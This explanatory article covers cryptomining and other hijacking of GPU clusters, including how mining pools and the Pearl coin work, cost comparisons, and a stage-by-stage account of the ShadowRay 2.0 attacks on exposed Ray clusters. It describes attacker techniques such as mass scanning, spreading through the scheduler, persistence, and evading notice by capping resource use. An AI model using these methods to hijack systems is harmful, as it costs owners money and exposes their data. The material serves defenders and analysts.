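# Cryptomining and Other Hijacking of GPU Clusters: How It Works and How It Is Detected

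## Mining, GPU clusters and what counts as hijacking

Resource hijacking is the use of someone else's computing resources without permission. Its best-known form is cryptojacking, in which the intruder runs a miner, a program that solves computational puzzles in return for cryptocurrency. Early cases involved website visitors' laptops and ordinary servers. Clusters of graphics processors (GPUs), which carry out thousands of calculations at once, have since become targets too, because companies and universities have bought them in large numbers to train and run AI models. A hijacker may also use the GPUs for something other than mining.

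### How mining works

A cryptocurrency such as Bitcoin keeps a public ledger of transactions, and miners extend it one block at a time. To add a block, a miner has to find an input whose hash is small enough. A hash function turns any input into a number of fixed length, and nobody knows a way to predict that number other than by computing it. Recabarren and Carbunar (2017), in *Hardening Stratum, the Bitcoin Pool Mining Protocol*, write the condition as

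$$H^2(\text{nonce} \,||\, F) < \text{target}$$

Here $F$ is the block's data (the hash of the previous block, a digest of the new transactions, a timestamp and so on), the nonce is a number the miner chooses, and $H^2$ means applying the hash function SHA-256 twice. If the result is too large, the miner changes the nonce and tries again. This scheme is called proof of work because a valid nonce is evidence that someone did a lot of hashing.

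Each hash has an independent chance of yielding a block. Rosenfeld (2011), in *Analysis of Bitcoin Pooled Mining Reward Systems*, gives this chance as $1/(2^{32}D)$, where $D$ is a difficulty that the network adjusts from time to time. A machine computing $h$ hashes a second therefore finds an average of $ht/(2^{32}D)$ blocks in $t$ seconds. Rosenfeld's example is a computer doing a billion hashes a second when $D$ was 1,690,906 and a block paid 50 bitcoins. It earns an average of 0.595 bitcoins a day, but has only about a 1.2% chance of earning anything on a given day. The owner waits roughly three months on average for a first payment, and the expected remaining wait is the same even after three months without one.

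Mining pools smooth this out. A pool sets its own, much easier target and accepts every hash that meets it as a "share", which is proof of a unit of work even though it almost never completes a block. At the share difficulty Rosenfeld uses, the same computer would find about 20,000 shares a day, or about one every four seconds. *Examining Attacks on Consensus and Incentive Systems in Proof-of-Work Blockchains* (2024) reports that more than 90% of mining goes through pools.

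Miners and pools commonly talk to each other in a protocol called Stratum. Recabarren and Carbunar recorded the exchange between a commercial mining machine and F2Pool, a large pool:

1. The miner subscribes, with a message describing its capabilities.
2. It logs in under an account name. One account can cover many machines, and pools at the time ignored the password.
3. The pool sets the difficulty of the shares it will accept, and may change it later in the day.
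4. The pool sends a job, meaning the data that go into $F$.
5. The miner tries one nonce after another and returns any that meets the pool's target.
6. The pool rebuilds the puzzle, checks the answer and credits the account. It rejects shares that arrive too late.

Steps 4 to 6 then repeat for as long as the miner runs. Pools convert the credit into money in different ways. Under pay-per-share, the pool pays a fixed sum for every valid share, whether or not it finds a block. Other pools pay only when they find a block, and split the reward in proportion to recent shares. Pay-per-share pools charge higher fees because they carry the risk of not finding a block, according to *Hashpower allocation in Pay-per-Share blockchain mining pools* (2025).

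Mining requires only computing time from a victim. The miner has no use for customer records or model weights, because the pool supplies all the input. Even weak machines are useful, because a pool gives them easier puzzles and pays according to the number and difficulty of the shares. *Malicious cryptocurrency miners* (2019) points out that even a phone can contribute. It also matters little if the owner notices and stops the mining after a day, because by Rosenfeld's analysis a fair pool pays intermittent miners the same average amount per share as continuous ones.

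Mining traffic is also small. Recabarren and Carbunar collected only 138 megabytes in total from mining equipment in the United States and Venezuela. That equipment was built specifically to mine Bitcoin, but the figure should carry over reasonably well to GPUs, because a pool raises the difficulty for fast machines to limit the number of shares it has to process.

Payments to hijackers are hard to trace, though not invisible. A hijacker can collect from a mining pool with an account or wallet address, without giving a name. Turning the coins into ordinary money usually requires an exchange. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, reported that 65% of 120 popular exchanges had weak or porous identity checks in the third quarter of 2019. About a third of the exchanges traded in privacy coins, which hide who paid whom. These coins include Monero, which appears most often in hijacking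 reports. Investigators can sometimes see payouts to a hijacker's address on the pool's own pages and still not know whose address it is.

(The puzzle varies from coin to coin. Some are designed for ordinary processors, others suit GPUs, and a few newer ones use matrix multiplication, the arithmetic that AI models run on.)

### What a GPU cluster is made of

In *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers* (2026), the Bath mathematician James Davenport explains that a supercomputer is many computers wired closely together. His example from 2020 is a computer with two 24-core processors and 192 gigabytes of memory, connected to its neighbours by a network with a delay of less than a microsecond. A GPU cluster is built the same way, except that each server, or node, often has eight GPUs as well.

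Clusters have a fast network because training a large model involves splitting the model or its data across many GPUs, which must constantly exchange results. Mining doesn't need this network because each GPU can search its own range of nonces independently, so a hijacker can profit from even one idle GPU. Clusters also have shared storage, a file system that all the nodes can read, so that researchers don't have to copy data between nodes. As a result, the other nodes can usually access a program saved on one of them.

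Users usually submit a job to a scheduler, which chooses free nodes and starts the job on them. Slurm, common at research centres, keeps a queue of jobs with the number of GPUs and hours each one requests. Kubernetes starts and restarts containers, which package a program with the software it depends on, and groups them into units called pods. Ray, an open-source framework, spreads Python and AI jobs over the nodes of a cluster. Many sites run Ray on top of Kubernetes.

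To find out who is using a GPU, an administrator has to work back through several records. The GPU driver lists the IDs of the processes using the chip. The operating system links each process ID to a program name and a user ID. The scheduler links the job to an account, and the login system links the account to a person, or at least to a password or key. If any of these links fails, the administrator can see that the GPU is busy but can't tell who is using it.

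All of them fail in practice. Many clusters rely on SSH keys for login, which are pairs of files that replace a password. Davenport notes that an administrator holds a user's public key but cannot tell whether the private one is properly protected, or even which machine it is on. In the records, a thief with the private key looks the same as the user. Schedulers may not identify the person at all. Ray's interface for submitting jobs accepts work without any login, on the assumption that only trusted people can reach it. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes attackers submitting mining jobs that way to clusters exposed to the internet. Many containers also run under a generic user such as root, the administrator account, so the user number doesn't identify a particular person.

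Process names, process IDs and GPU-use readings on a node are not reliable ways to spot a miner. Lumelsky and Elbaz followed attackers who renamed their miner to look like a Python process. In *CryptoGuard*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran a CPU miner that changed its process ID every few seconds, which makes it awkward to find and stop by hand. In one of the hijacked clusters, Ray's dashboard showed 0% GPU use while 23.9 GB of GPU memory was in use.

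### What counts as hijacking

Security teams take much of their vocabulary from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. Its technique T1496, MITRE ATT&CK's *Resource Hijacking* (2019), covers adversaries who use "co-opted systems" for resource-intensive tasks, possibly at the expense of the system's availability. In September 2024 MITRE added four sub-techniques:

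- **T1496.001, Compute Hijacking.** The attacker takes processing power. MITRE ATT&CK (2024) gives mining as a common purpose, and servers, cloud systems and containers as common targets.
- **T1496.002, Bandwidth Hijacking.** The attacker takes the network connection, for instance to sell it to a proxy service or to scan the internet for more victims.
- **T1496.003, SMS Pumping.** The attacker makes a victim's messaging system send texts to phone numbers that earn money from the traffic.
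- **T1496.004, Cloud Service Hijacking.** The attacker runs up usage on a hosted service, such as bulk email or a cloud-hosted AI model.

A hijacked GPU cluster belongs under the first heading, which covers any resource-intensive task, including training a model on stolen GPUs. But before the October 2026 release of ATT&CK, all fourteen groups, programs and campaigns listed on the Compute Hijacking page involved mining, and only the entry for ShadowRay, the earlier campaign against Ray clusters, mentioned GPUs. The detection advice mostly concerned heavy CPU use, which mining on GPUs need not cause.

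Hijacking differs from data theft in what the attacker takes, but one break-in can easily involve both, since access good enough to start a miner is often good enough to copy files. It differs from denial of service in aim, because a denial-of-service attacker wants the system to stop working, whereas a miner earns money only while the machine keeps running. The effect on the victim can still be the same. CERT-EU, which handles security incidents for the EU institutions, reports that one victim of the WannaMine mining worm found nearly all of its systems unusable because their processors were overloaded. MITRE's separate catalogue of threats to AI systems, MITRE ATLAS (2020), also distinguishes attacks by aim. It reserves the term "cost harvesting" for attackers who drive up usage to hurt the victim financially, as opposed to those who want the resources for themselves.

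Authorised mining can use the same program, compute the same hashes and connect to the same pool as cryptojacking, which Park and colleagues name as a reason why cryptojacking is hard to detect. The difference is whether the owner allowed it, and power readings and process lists do not show that. A detector can therefore establish at most that a machine is mining, not whether it has been hijacked.

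Three cases show how far MITRE's wording stretches. An outsider who breaks into a cluster and installs a miner fits it exactly.

An employee who runs a private job on the company's GPUs is harder to classify. The employee has a valid account and hasn't broken into anything, so the login records will look normal. The job counts as hijacking only if "co-opted" means diverted from the owner's purposes rather than captured. That is a fair reading, but it makes the answer depend on the employer's rules. If they clearly ban private jobs, the job is hijacking. If they don't mention private jobs, or the lab has always let people use idle GPUs at weekends, it probably isn't.

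The tenant who rents GPUs with a stolen card fits worst. Nobody has taken over the provider's machines, which are doing what the provider sold them to do, for a customer it accepted. The wrong lies in the payment, and most people would call it fraud. On the broader test of permission it still counts, because the provider agreed only on the strength of a false identity. For a defender the practical difference is large: the evidence sits in billing and sign-up records, and a search of the node for signs of intrusion may well find none. (An intruder who steals a company's cloud password and starts new machines on its bill is a different matter. MITRE's detection advice covers unauthorised machines of that sort explicitly.)

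### From web browsers to AI clusters

Much early cryptojacking ran in web browsers. The service Coinhive offered website owners a script that mined Monero on their visitors' computers, and criminals planted the same script in hacked sites. Coinhive closed in March 2019. ENISA recorded a 78% drop in browser-based cases in the second half of that year and found that criminals were turning to powerful servers and cloud systems.

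Servers had been under attack for some time by then. WannaMine was spreading in early 2018, and in November of that year St Francis Xavier University in Canada shut down its entire network to stop a mining attack. Another CERT-EU memo describes two groups, Rocke and Pacha, that targeted cloud servers. From April 2018, Rocke's malware killed rival miners on the machines it infected.

The best-known cloud case of the period is Tesla's. In February 2018 the security firm RedLock announced that intruders had found one of Tesla's Kubernetes consoles, which had no password, according to Fortune (2018). One pod contained credentials for Tesla's Amazon cloud account, which exposed a storage area holding vehicle telemetry, and the intruders ran miners at Tesla's expense. According to TechTarget, they set up a private pool instead of joining a public one that might be on a blocklist, and hid its address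 behind Cloudflare, a service that relays web traffic. The SSL Store's *Tesla gets Crypto-jacked, Cloud used to mine cryptocurrency* adds that processor use on the console was not very high, probably because the intruders had capped it. Trend Micro's *Tesla and Jenkins Servers Fall Victim to Cryptominers* found no information on how long the operation ran or how much it mined.

In May 2020 intruders broke into supercomputers across Europe, but the evidence that they did so to mine cryptocurrency is limited. *European supercomputers, victims of cryptojacking* (2020), published by Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, counted nearly a dozen affected sites in Switzerland, Germany and the United Kingdom, and gave Monero mining as the purpose. The security team of EGI, a federation of European computing centres, also warned of a group using stolen SSH logins to move between academic data centres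 and mine on their processors. But SecurityWeek reported that the warning covered two incidents that might not be connected, and EGI (2020) later wrote of mining malware only "in some instances". The University of Edinburgh, whose ARCHER machine was among those taken offline, flatly denied that its case involved mining, according to The Block's *Academic super-computers targeted by malicious crypto miners* (2020).

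Davenport, the incident commander at Bath, also doubts the mining story and thinks the mining may have been camouflage. The Bath team believed that the intruders had reached its cluster from other centres where Bath's users also had accounts. The team found signs of preparatory work, but no evidence either way on whether the intruders had taken anything. The cluster was offline for nine days. Another British centre reported that its intruder had gained root access, using files that included what was probably a toolkit for altering logs. Six years later, Davenport writes, the unclassified research community still does not know how the attack worked. Mining seems likely at some of the sites, but it has not been established as the motive for the whole wave.

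The mining EGI warned about in 2020 ran on ordinary processors. The move to AI clusters became public in March 2024, when the security firm Oligo reported the original ShadowRay attacks. Oligo describes them as the first known attack campaign to exploit AI workloads in the wild.

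## What a hijacked GPU earns and what it costs the owner

In mid-November 2026, a hijacker using a server with eight Nvidia H100s, a common AI data-centre chip, could have mined roughly $2,000 to $2,800 worth of a coin called Pearl in 30 days. Renting that server for those 30 days would have cost $15,800 to $20,300. On those figures, the owner loses about $6 to $10 for every dollar the hijacker makes. Mining older coins would earn the hijacker far less for the same loss to the owner.

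### Which coins suit which chips

GPUs are no use for mining Bitcoin because chips built only for its hash function are far faster. Ethereum was the main coin for GPU miners for years, until it switched in September 2022 to proof of stake, in which people who lock up coins extend the ledger and nobody mines. The GPU miners moved to smaller coins, most of which pay very little. MiningBoard's *Nvidia H100 NVL*, a page on one version of the H100, showed in August 2026 that the chip lost $0.14 a day mining with Autolykos2, an older GPU puzzle, after $0.96 of electricity. A hijacker doesn't pay for the electricity but would still take in only about $0.82 a day.

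Monero suits CPUs because its algorithm, RandomX, makes the miner run randomly generated programs, which CPUs handle well and GPUs handle badly. Vumetric's *Cryptominers hijack $53 worth of system resources to earn $1* (2022) called it the most profitable coin to mine on CPUs. The usual Monero miner, XMRig, runs on almost any server and doesn't need a working GPU driver, so many attackers who break into GPU nodes mine only on the CPUs. The owner can still lose GPU time, because the CPUs prepare the data that the GPUs work on.

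Pearl, launched on 27 April 2026, is different because its puzzle is matrix multiplication, which AI chips do extremely well.

### How Pearl's puzzle works

Komargodski, Schen and Weinstein (2025), in *Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication*, set out to replace Bitcoin's otherwise pointless hashing with a calculation that somebody might want. Weinstein now runs Pearl Research Labs, the company behind the coin. In their scheme a miner who needs the product of two $n \times n$ matrices, $A$ and $B$, gets a chance at a mining reward for very little extra work:

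1. The miner hashes $A$, $B$ and a fresh random seed, and uses the result to generate two matrices of noise, $E$ and $F$. Nobody can work these out before the seed appears.
2. The miner multiplies the noisy matrices, $A' = A + E$ and $B' = B + F$, in small square tiles. Each tile of the answer builds up as a running sum:

$$C'^{(\ell)}_{i,j} = C'^{(\ell-1)}_{i,j} + A'_{i,\ell} B'_{\ell,j}$$

3. The miner hashes the intermediate values of these sums. A hash below the target wins, as in Bitcoin.
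4. The miner removes the noise to recover the product it wanted:

$$AB = C' - \big(AF + E(B+F)\big)$$

The difficulty is in keeping the computation in step 4 small. If $E$ and $F$ were completely random, removing them would take two more full multiplications. An honest miner would then do three multiplications, while a cheat who didn't care about the answer could stop after one. So the noise has low rank, meaning each noise matrix is the product of a tall, thin matrix and a short, wide one. If their narrow side is $r$, removing the noise takes on the order of $n^2r$ operations, against $n^3$ for the main multiplication. With $n = 10{,}000$ and $r = 100$, this adds about 4% to the computation.

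Low-rank noise gives miners another way to cheat. A miner could set $A$ and $B$ to zero, leaving only $E \times F$, which is quick to compute because $E$ and $F$ have low rank. To prevent this, the miner has to hash the running sums and not just the final answer. Each step of a sum multiplies two tiles that look random on their own, whatever $A$ and $B$ are. Komargodski and colleagues have reasons to conjecture, but have not proved, that there is no substantially faster way to compute all the intermediate values.

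If the conjecture is right, multiplying two matrices of zeros is as hard as multiplying any others. That makes the puzzle secure, but it also means a miner with no real problem to solve has as good a chance of a reward as one running an AI model.

### Pearl's size and the dispute over its usefulness

*The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (June 2026), a study of the live Pearl network, concludes that Pearl's miners do no useful AI work. The researchers wrote their own miner, and mining pools accepted 44 shares from it, which supports their point that the protocol doesn't check where the matrices come from. All 8,012 machines they looked at on the network had hardware capable of inference (running a trained AI model), but the most widely used mining program appeared to contain no inference code. That last finding rests on a search of the program's text strings, which the study calls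 suggestive but not conclusive.

Pearl's defenders cite Together AI, a cloud company that sells access to a Pearl-linked language model at more than 25% below the usual price. *Pearl (PRL)* (Philpot, 2026), written for the mining company Luxor, argues that the mechanism is sound and that this service shows it working with real customers. The June study counters that Together AI runs the model on its own GPUs, separately from the mining network, and only uses Pearl coins to fund the discount. The two sources disagree about whether the service's calculations produce mining proofs.

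Even if Philpot is right about that, it is one service on a very large network, and Philpot accepts that most current mining is work nobody asked for. 方 (2026) likewise reported in late September, in *Pearl 區塊鏈整合 AI 推論 挖礦獎勵透過 PoUW 模式提供算力*, that unpaid work still took up most of the computing power. The evidence probably doesn't support "zero", but "very little" looks safe.

The study measured the network's total speed at 24 EH/s (exahashes per second, a unit carried over from older coins). It estimated that this was equivalent to about 320,000 RTX 3090s, a gaming card from 2020, drawing 112 megawatts, assuming about 75 TH/s (terahashes per second) and 350 watts per card. By mid-November the network had reached 83.66 EH/s, according to MiningBoard's *PearlHash*. The same conversion would give 1.1 million cards, but that is probably too high if miners have moved to faster chips and software.

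Pearl also seems to have made cheap GPUs more expensive to rent. On the rental marketplace vast.ai, the study found that prices for budget cards rose by an average of 38%, while the share in use rose from 57% to 94%. According to the study, Pearl was probably a cause, but its effect cannot be separated from that of other demand. The study's before-and-after comparison is weaker because it dates Pearl's launch to about March, whereas Philpot and 方 both give 27 April. The price of the RTX 3090 is stronger evidence. Its median had been about 15 cents an hour for six months, and after a popular mining program became public on 15 May, it rose 90% in two weeks. These findings do not show that Pearl raised rental prices for data-centre chips such as the H100.

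A hijacker has no reason to care whether the work is useful and can feed the miner random matrices. Pearl mining resembles ordinary AI arithmetic, which makes GPU readings harder for the defender to interpret.

### The sum for one node

The hijacker's revenue and the owner's loss are

$$\text{revenue} = \text{GPUs} \times \text{days} \times \text{coins per GPU-day} \times \text{price}$$

$$\text{loss} = \text{GPUs} \times \text{hours} \times \text{rental price} + \text{cost of delay}$$

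A GPU's expected share of the coins equals its share of the network's speed. In mid-November, MiningBoard listed a reward of 2,175 coins per block and one block every 194 seconds, or about 969,000 coins a day across the network. An H100 runs at 500 to 700 TH/s, according to the June study, so it would receive 5.8 to 8.1 coins a day, worth $8.90 to $12.50 at $1.54 a coin. MiningBoard's revenue figure, $0.0168 a day for each TH/s, is about 6% lower and gives $8.40 to $11.76 a day. At that lower rate, eight H100s would earn $2,016 to $2,822 in 30 days.

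The owner loses 5,760 GPU-hours when eight GPUs are hijacked for 30 days. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives mid-October rental prices of $2.74 an hour in actual transactions and a median of $3.53 in advertisements. At those prices, the loss is $15,782 to $20,333 before any cost of delay, or 5.6 to 10.1 times the hijacker's revenue.

This ratio changes over time. In May an H100 earned 2.15 coins an hour, several times its November rate, because far fewer machines were competing for the coins. At the June study's price of $0.76 a coin, a node would have made about $9,400 in 30 days. The median rent for H100s and the slightly newer H200s on vast.ai was then $4.04 an hour, so the owner's loss would have been only 2.5 times the hijacker's gain.

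Without Pearl, the ratio is much higher. Kryptex's *NVIDIA H200* puts the chip's average profit from mining each day's best coin at about $2 a day after electricity. That average covers the year to August 2026, most of which was before Pearl.

| Eight GPUs for 30 days | Hijacker's gain | Owner's loss | Loss per $1 gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, Pearl, May 2026 | $9,400 | $23,300 | $2.50 |
| H100, Pearl, November 2026 | $2,000–2,800 | $15,800–20,300 | $6–10 |
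| H200, best coin each day, year to August 2026 | $480 | $15,800–20,300 | $33–42 |
| H100, Autolykos2, August 2026 | $200 | $15,800–20,300 | $80–103 |

The bottom three rows use the October rents for an H100. The H200 row is the roughest estimate, since an H200 usually costs more to rent and a hijacker would also keep the money an honest miner spends on electricity.

The November estimate of the hijacker's revenue could be too high or too low. 方 reported that Pearl's price jumped 67% in one day in late September, and Philpot noted in June that the coin traded only on small exchanges, where selling a large amount may push the price down. But in September, Pearl announced a change that should roughly double the speed of compatible chips. If H100s now run at twice the speed assumed here, the hijacker's revenue doubles and the ratio falls to between 3 and 5.

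The owner's cost depends even more on circumstances. An intruder who starts new machines on a company's cloud account adds to its bill, possibly by more than the table shows. *Hyperscalers List GPUs at Nearly 2× the GPU-Cloud Price, Fluence Research Finds* (2026), a press release from the vendor Fluence carried by NewsBTC, reports that the largest cloud companies' list prices are nearly double those of specialist GPU clouds, and that a three-year commitment cuts the median price by 48%. Newer chips also increase the cost. Renting eight of Nvidia's B200s for 30 days costs about $54,800 at the late-November price of $9.52 per GPU-hour given in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

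An organisation that owns its GPUs and has left them idle loses much less. At 400 watts each and 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, running eight H100s for 30 days costs about $230 in electricity, excluding cooling and the rest of the server. The hijacker then gains roughly 9 to 12 times what the owner loses. Rental price fairly measures the loss only when somebody would have used the GPUs or is paying for them by the hour.

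### Sysdig's estimate of $53 per dollar

An older, much-quoted figure from Sysdig's *2022 Cloud-Native Threat Report* puts the victim's loss at $53 for every dollar mined. Sysdig, a cloud security company, traced more than $8,100 in cryptocurrency to a criminal group called TeamTNT and put the cost to the victims at more than $430,000.

The larger number appears to be an estimate of the victims' costs, not a total of their invoices. According to Dark Reading's *Container Supply Chain Attacks Cash In on Cryptojacking*, Sysdig calculated that mining one Monero coin on a rented Amazon server cost about $11,000, and found wallets holding about 40 coins. Forty times $11,000 is $440,000, close to the published total. The coins were worth about $200 each, so the ratio of the victims' costs to the attackers' earnings is essentially $11,000 divided by $200.

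Infosecurity Magazine's *Crypto-Thieves Cost Victims 53 Times What They Make* cautions that Sysdig studied a single campaign and ten wallets, and may have missed others. Missing wallets would make the totals for earnings and cost too low but would hardly affect their ratio, because the cost estimate rises with the number of coins. The size of the hijacked servers also matters little, because Sysdig found that a bigger server mines faster but costs proportionately more. The ratio does depend on the prices of Monero and Amazon's servers, and the estimate uses 2022 prices for both. The estimate is also for CPUs, so it is a poor guide to what an owner loses when someone mines Pearl on H100s.

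### Other uses for stolen GPUs

Renting out an H100 can earn more than four times as much as mining on it. In mid-November, MiningBoard listed a profit of $8.77 a day from mining Pearl on the SXM version of the chip, and up to $38.45 a day from renting it out for AI work. A hijacker may still prefer mining, because tenants expect a reliable machine and complain when it disappears, while a mining pool pays anyone who joins for as long as they keep mining.

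Reselling access to a language model is one way around this, since the customers never use the machine directly. Security companies call the theft of such access LLMjacking. Usually, a thief gets a password or access key for a company's account with a model provider, then sells other people access to the model through a relay. The victim pays for every request. This doesn't involve the victim's GPUs, so it belongs under MITRE's Cloud Service Hijacking. The formula for the owner's loss doesn't apply either, because the bill can grow until it reaches the account's spending limit, however few GPUs the victim owns.

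If the victim runs a model on its own servers, the same scheme does use the victim's GPUs. The victim then loses GPU time, and its legitimate users get slower answers. An intruder with no customers can also use the hijacked model to power an attack agent, a program that asks a language model to plan and carry out the steps of a break-in. A commercial provider might notice the agent's requests and close the account, but on a hijacked server nobody might be reading them, and the victim pays for the computing.

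Password cracking is an older use. Well-run services store hashes of their users' passwords, so a thief who steals the list has to guess passwords, hash each guess and look for a match. As in mining, the guesses are independent, so a GPU can test huge numbers of them at once. The payoff depends on what the passwords open and has no market price, so the revenue formula doesn't apply. Cracking also needs no connection to a mining pool. The hijacker can copy in a list of hashes and later copy out the passwords, which leaves very little network traffic to detect.

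### Harms beyond the bill

Delay can cost more than the stolen GPU time. In a training job spread over several nodes, the fast GPUs wait for the slow ones at every step. Suppose a job uses 64 GPUs on eight nodes, and a miner on one node makes each step take 10% longer. A 30-day run then takes 33 days. At $2.74 per GPU-hour, the three extra days cost about $12,600, although the miner ran on only eight of the GPUs. If the miner got a tenth of the node's normal mining output, the hijacker would earn perhaps $200 to $280. A quiet miner on a busy cluster can therefore do more damage per dollar earned than one that takes over a whole node. This estimate excludes the staff time spent working out why the run is slow.

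The break-in may also expose data worth far more than the computing time. Programs on a GPU node often need keys for cloud storage, code repositories and databases, and those keys may sit in files or settings that the intruder can read, as Tesla's did. On an AI cluster, the shared storage may also hold model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which can take the whole cluster months to train. Even after stopping the miner, the owner has to replace every key the intruder could have reached, and may never find out whether the weights were copied.

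A more speculative harm is to the electricity supply. In July 2026, *Experts warn hackers could shut down entire power grids* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported a warning that attackers could do this through hijacked cloud accounts, because AI training can cause spikes in energy use. GPUs draw much more power while calculating than while waiting, so a job that makes thousands of them start and stop together produces a large swing in demand. But at 400 watts per GPU, a swing of 100 megawatts would take 250,000 GPUs acting together. Cryptomining is also poorly suited to causing such swings, because a miner earns most by running constantly at full power, which keeps demand fairly steady.

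## How outsiders and insiders take over the GPUs

Most reported takeovers of AI systems have needed little skill. Software that manages AI jobs is designed to run programs that users submit, so an intruder who can reach it over the internet may only have to submit a miner. Owners often put such software online without a login, by mistake or for convenience. Other intruders exploit a bug, use a stolen cloud key or plant malware in a file that AI developers download. Some hijackers are insiders who already have an account or physical access to the machine, so they don't need to break in.

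### ShadowRay 2.0, stage by stage

The most detailed public account covers ShadowRay 2.0, a campaign against Ray clusters that Lumelsky and Elbaz of Oligo described on 18 November 2025. Oligo noticed the campaign early that month, but the attackers, who used the name IronErn440, may have been active since September 2024.

A Ray cluster has one head node and any number of worker nodes. The head node runs a web dashboard and hands out work. To submit a job, a user sends the head node a command, and Ray runs it. On the clusters in this campaign, anyone on the internet could submit a job.

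To find such clusters, the attackers first sent a harmless test job to large numbers of internet addresses. Any server that ran the job contacted interact.sh, a free service that security testers use to check whether a command has run. This showed the attackers which servers would run other jobs they sent. They later used hijacked clusters to search for more.

The attackers then sent real jobs through the same interface. Ray keeps each job's output and error messages and shows them on the dashboard, so when a script failed for lack of permission, the attackers could read why and send a corrected one. Lumelsky and Elbaz think a language model wrote many of the scripts, because they contain many explanatory comments and pointless status messages. This is plausible but hard to prove, and the attack works much the same either way.

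The attackers spread through each cluster using Ray's own scheduler, which normally chooses where a job runs but also lets a program request a particular node. Their script got a list of working nodes from Ray and submitted one job for each, so they did not have to break into the other machines. The jobs arrived the same way ordinary jobs do. One cluster had more than a thousand nodes, and Oligo estimated that it would cost over $3 million a year at cloud prices.

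Another script asked Ray how many CPUs and GPUs the cluster had and claimed about 60% of them. For CPUs, the calculation was

$$\text{CPUs claimed} = \max(1, \lfloor 0.6 \times \text{total CPUs} \rfloor)$$

so a cluster with 1,000 CPUs would lose 600. Lumelsky and Elbaz say the attackers did this to avoid notice. The limit seems to have applied to the share of the cluster they took and not to how hard each machine worked, because on the thousand-node cluster about 60% of the cluster was running at 100% CPU use. An administrator who looked only at the cluster's average would have seen a busy system with room to spare. A look at any one of the hijacked nodes would have shown a processor running flat out. Several other clusters showed 99% CPU use, so the attackers did not always keep to the limit.

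It is less clear how much they mined on GPUs. Lumelsky and Elbaz mention "significant GPU utilization" on several clusters but give no figures. They also treat the dashboard that showed 0% GPU use while GPU memory was occupied as a sign of a hidden miner. A language model loaded and waiting for requests would give the same readings, and XMRig, the miner they found there, mostly runs on CPUs. The evidence from the second half of November's attacks is better. By then the scripts checked for an Nvidia GPU and installed Rigel, a miner written for GPUs, and one of them contained the address of a pool for Zano, a coin mined on GPUs.

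To keep their access, the attackers added their own SSH key to the root account, installed services that started with the machine, and put commands in the file that runs whenever a user opens a terminal. A scheduled task downloaded a fresh script every 15 minutes from GitLab, a site where programmers store and share code. This repaired the infection if somebody had removed part of it, and let the attackers update every hijacked cluster by editing one file. GitLab removed the attackers' account on 5 November after Oligo reported it. The attackers were back on 10 November with an account on GitHub, a similar site. When GitHub blocked that account on 17 November, they opened another within two hours.

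They also fought off competitors. Several groups had found the same open clusters, and Oligo saw scripts that killed any process that had the name of a well-known miner or used more than 25% of a processor, except the attackers' own. The scripts then blocked the addresses and network ports of rival mining pools, so that a competitor who got in later couldn't earn anything. The 25% rule conflicts with the effort to stay hidden, because a training job can easily use that much, and an owner who may overlook a miner for weeks will probably ask why a training run has died. Lumelsky and Elbaz report that the attackers often killed legitimate work.

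The attackers did more than mine cryptocurrency. One command session stayed open for 22 hours. They copied database passwords from the settings of running jobs, including one that gave full control of a database behind a live product. From one server they could reach a shared drive with a 240 GB archive of a company's source code, models and datasets. They also ran a denial-of-service tool against a network port that mining pools commonly use, so they may have been attacking rivals' pools as well as rivals' miners.

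The attackers in the earlier ShadowRay campaign, which Oligo traced to late 2023 and disclosed in March 2024, got in the same way. They also ran miners and stole passwords and data from AI jobs. Oligo believes that different people carried out the 2025 attacks. The newer attackers mostly added automation, using scripts that updated themselves and spread from node to node and from cluster to cluster.

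### How many clusters are exposed

Lumelsky and Elbaz report over 200,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet in one passage and more than 230,000 in another. The lower figure, which news coverage repeated widely, comes from Shodan, a search engine that scans the internet for connected devices, and should be interpreted with care.

Some of these servers are honeypots, decoys that security researchers put online to watch attackers. Oligo doesn't estimate how many. Researchers had good reason to set up more after the publicity in March 2024, so part of the growth since then may be decoys. CyberScoop's *Hackers turn open-source AI framework into global cryptojacking operation* reports that Oligo had confirmed only a portion of the servers as vulnerable or compromised. The earlier count is also uncertain. Oligo's text gives it as "a few thousand", but its map caption calls 200,000 a tenfold increase,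 which would imply about 20,000.

The figure is probably best treated as an upper limit on the number of Ray servers an attacker could have tried. It doesn't measure how many clusters were hijacked, and it can't be converted into a GPU count because Ray also runs on machines without GPUs.

### Is the missing login a flaw?

Both campaigns exploited the same weakness, which appears as CVE-2023-48022 in the public list of software vulnerabilities. The entry is labeled "disputed" because Ray's maintainers don't accept that it describes a flaw.

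They argue that Ray exists to run whatever code it receives. Ray's *Security* page says that the software doesn't differentiate between a tuning experiment and "a rootkit install", and that isolation "must be enforced outside of the Ray Cluster". The owner is supposed to put the cluster on a private network, let only trusted people reach it, and give separate clusters to users who need protection from each other. There is also a technical reason to rely on outside isolation. Ray's components constantly send each other Python objects in a format that can contain code to run, so a password on the dashboard alone would leave other ways in.

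Lumelsky and Elbaz reply that many owners don't do any of this. They also argue that calling the problem a matter of configuration has made it harder to find. Security scanners usually check a program's version number to see whether a newer version fixes a known flaw. No version of Ray fixes CVE-2023-48022, so such a scanner can't tell a well-protected cluster from an open one.

The two sides mostly agree about how Ray behaves but disagree about who should prevent the damage. The maintainers are right that a login can't replace a private network. But the attacks succeeded against people who had not read or followed the instructions, and only a safer default protects them.

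A second flaw lets attackers reach Ray even on a private network, which makes it harder to rely on network isolation alone. *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* (Saglam, 2026), published by Anyscale, the company that develops Ray, describes an attack on Ray running on a developer's laptop. The developer opens a malicious web page or sees a malicious advertisement. The page's web address then switches to point to the laptop itself, so the browser treats Ray and the page as parts of the same website and lets the page send Ray a job. A private network doesn't prevent this, because the request comes from the developer's own browser. The flaw was fixed in Ray 2.52.0 on 26 November 2025. In August 2026 the American cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, and gave federal agencies three days to deal with it.

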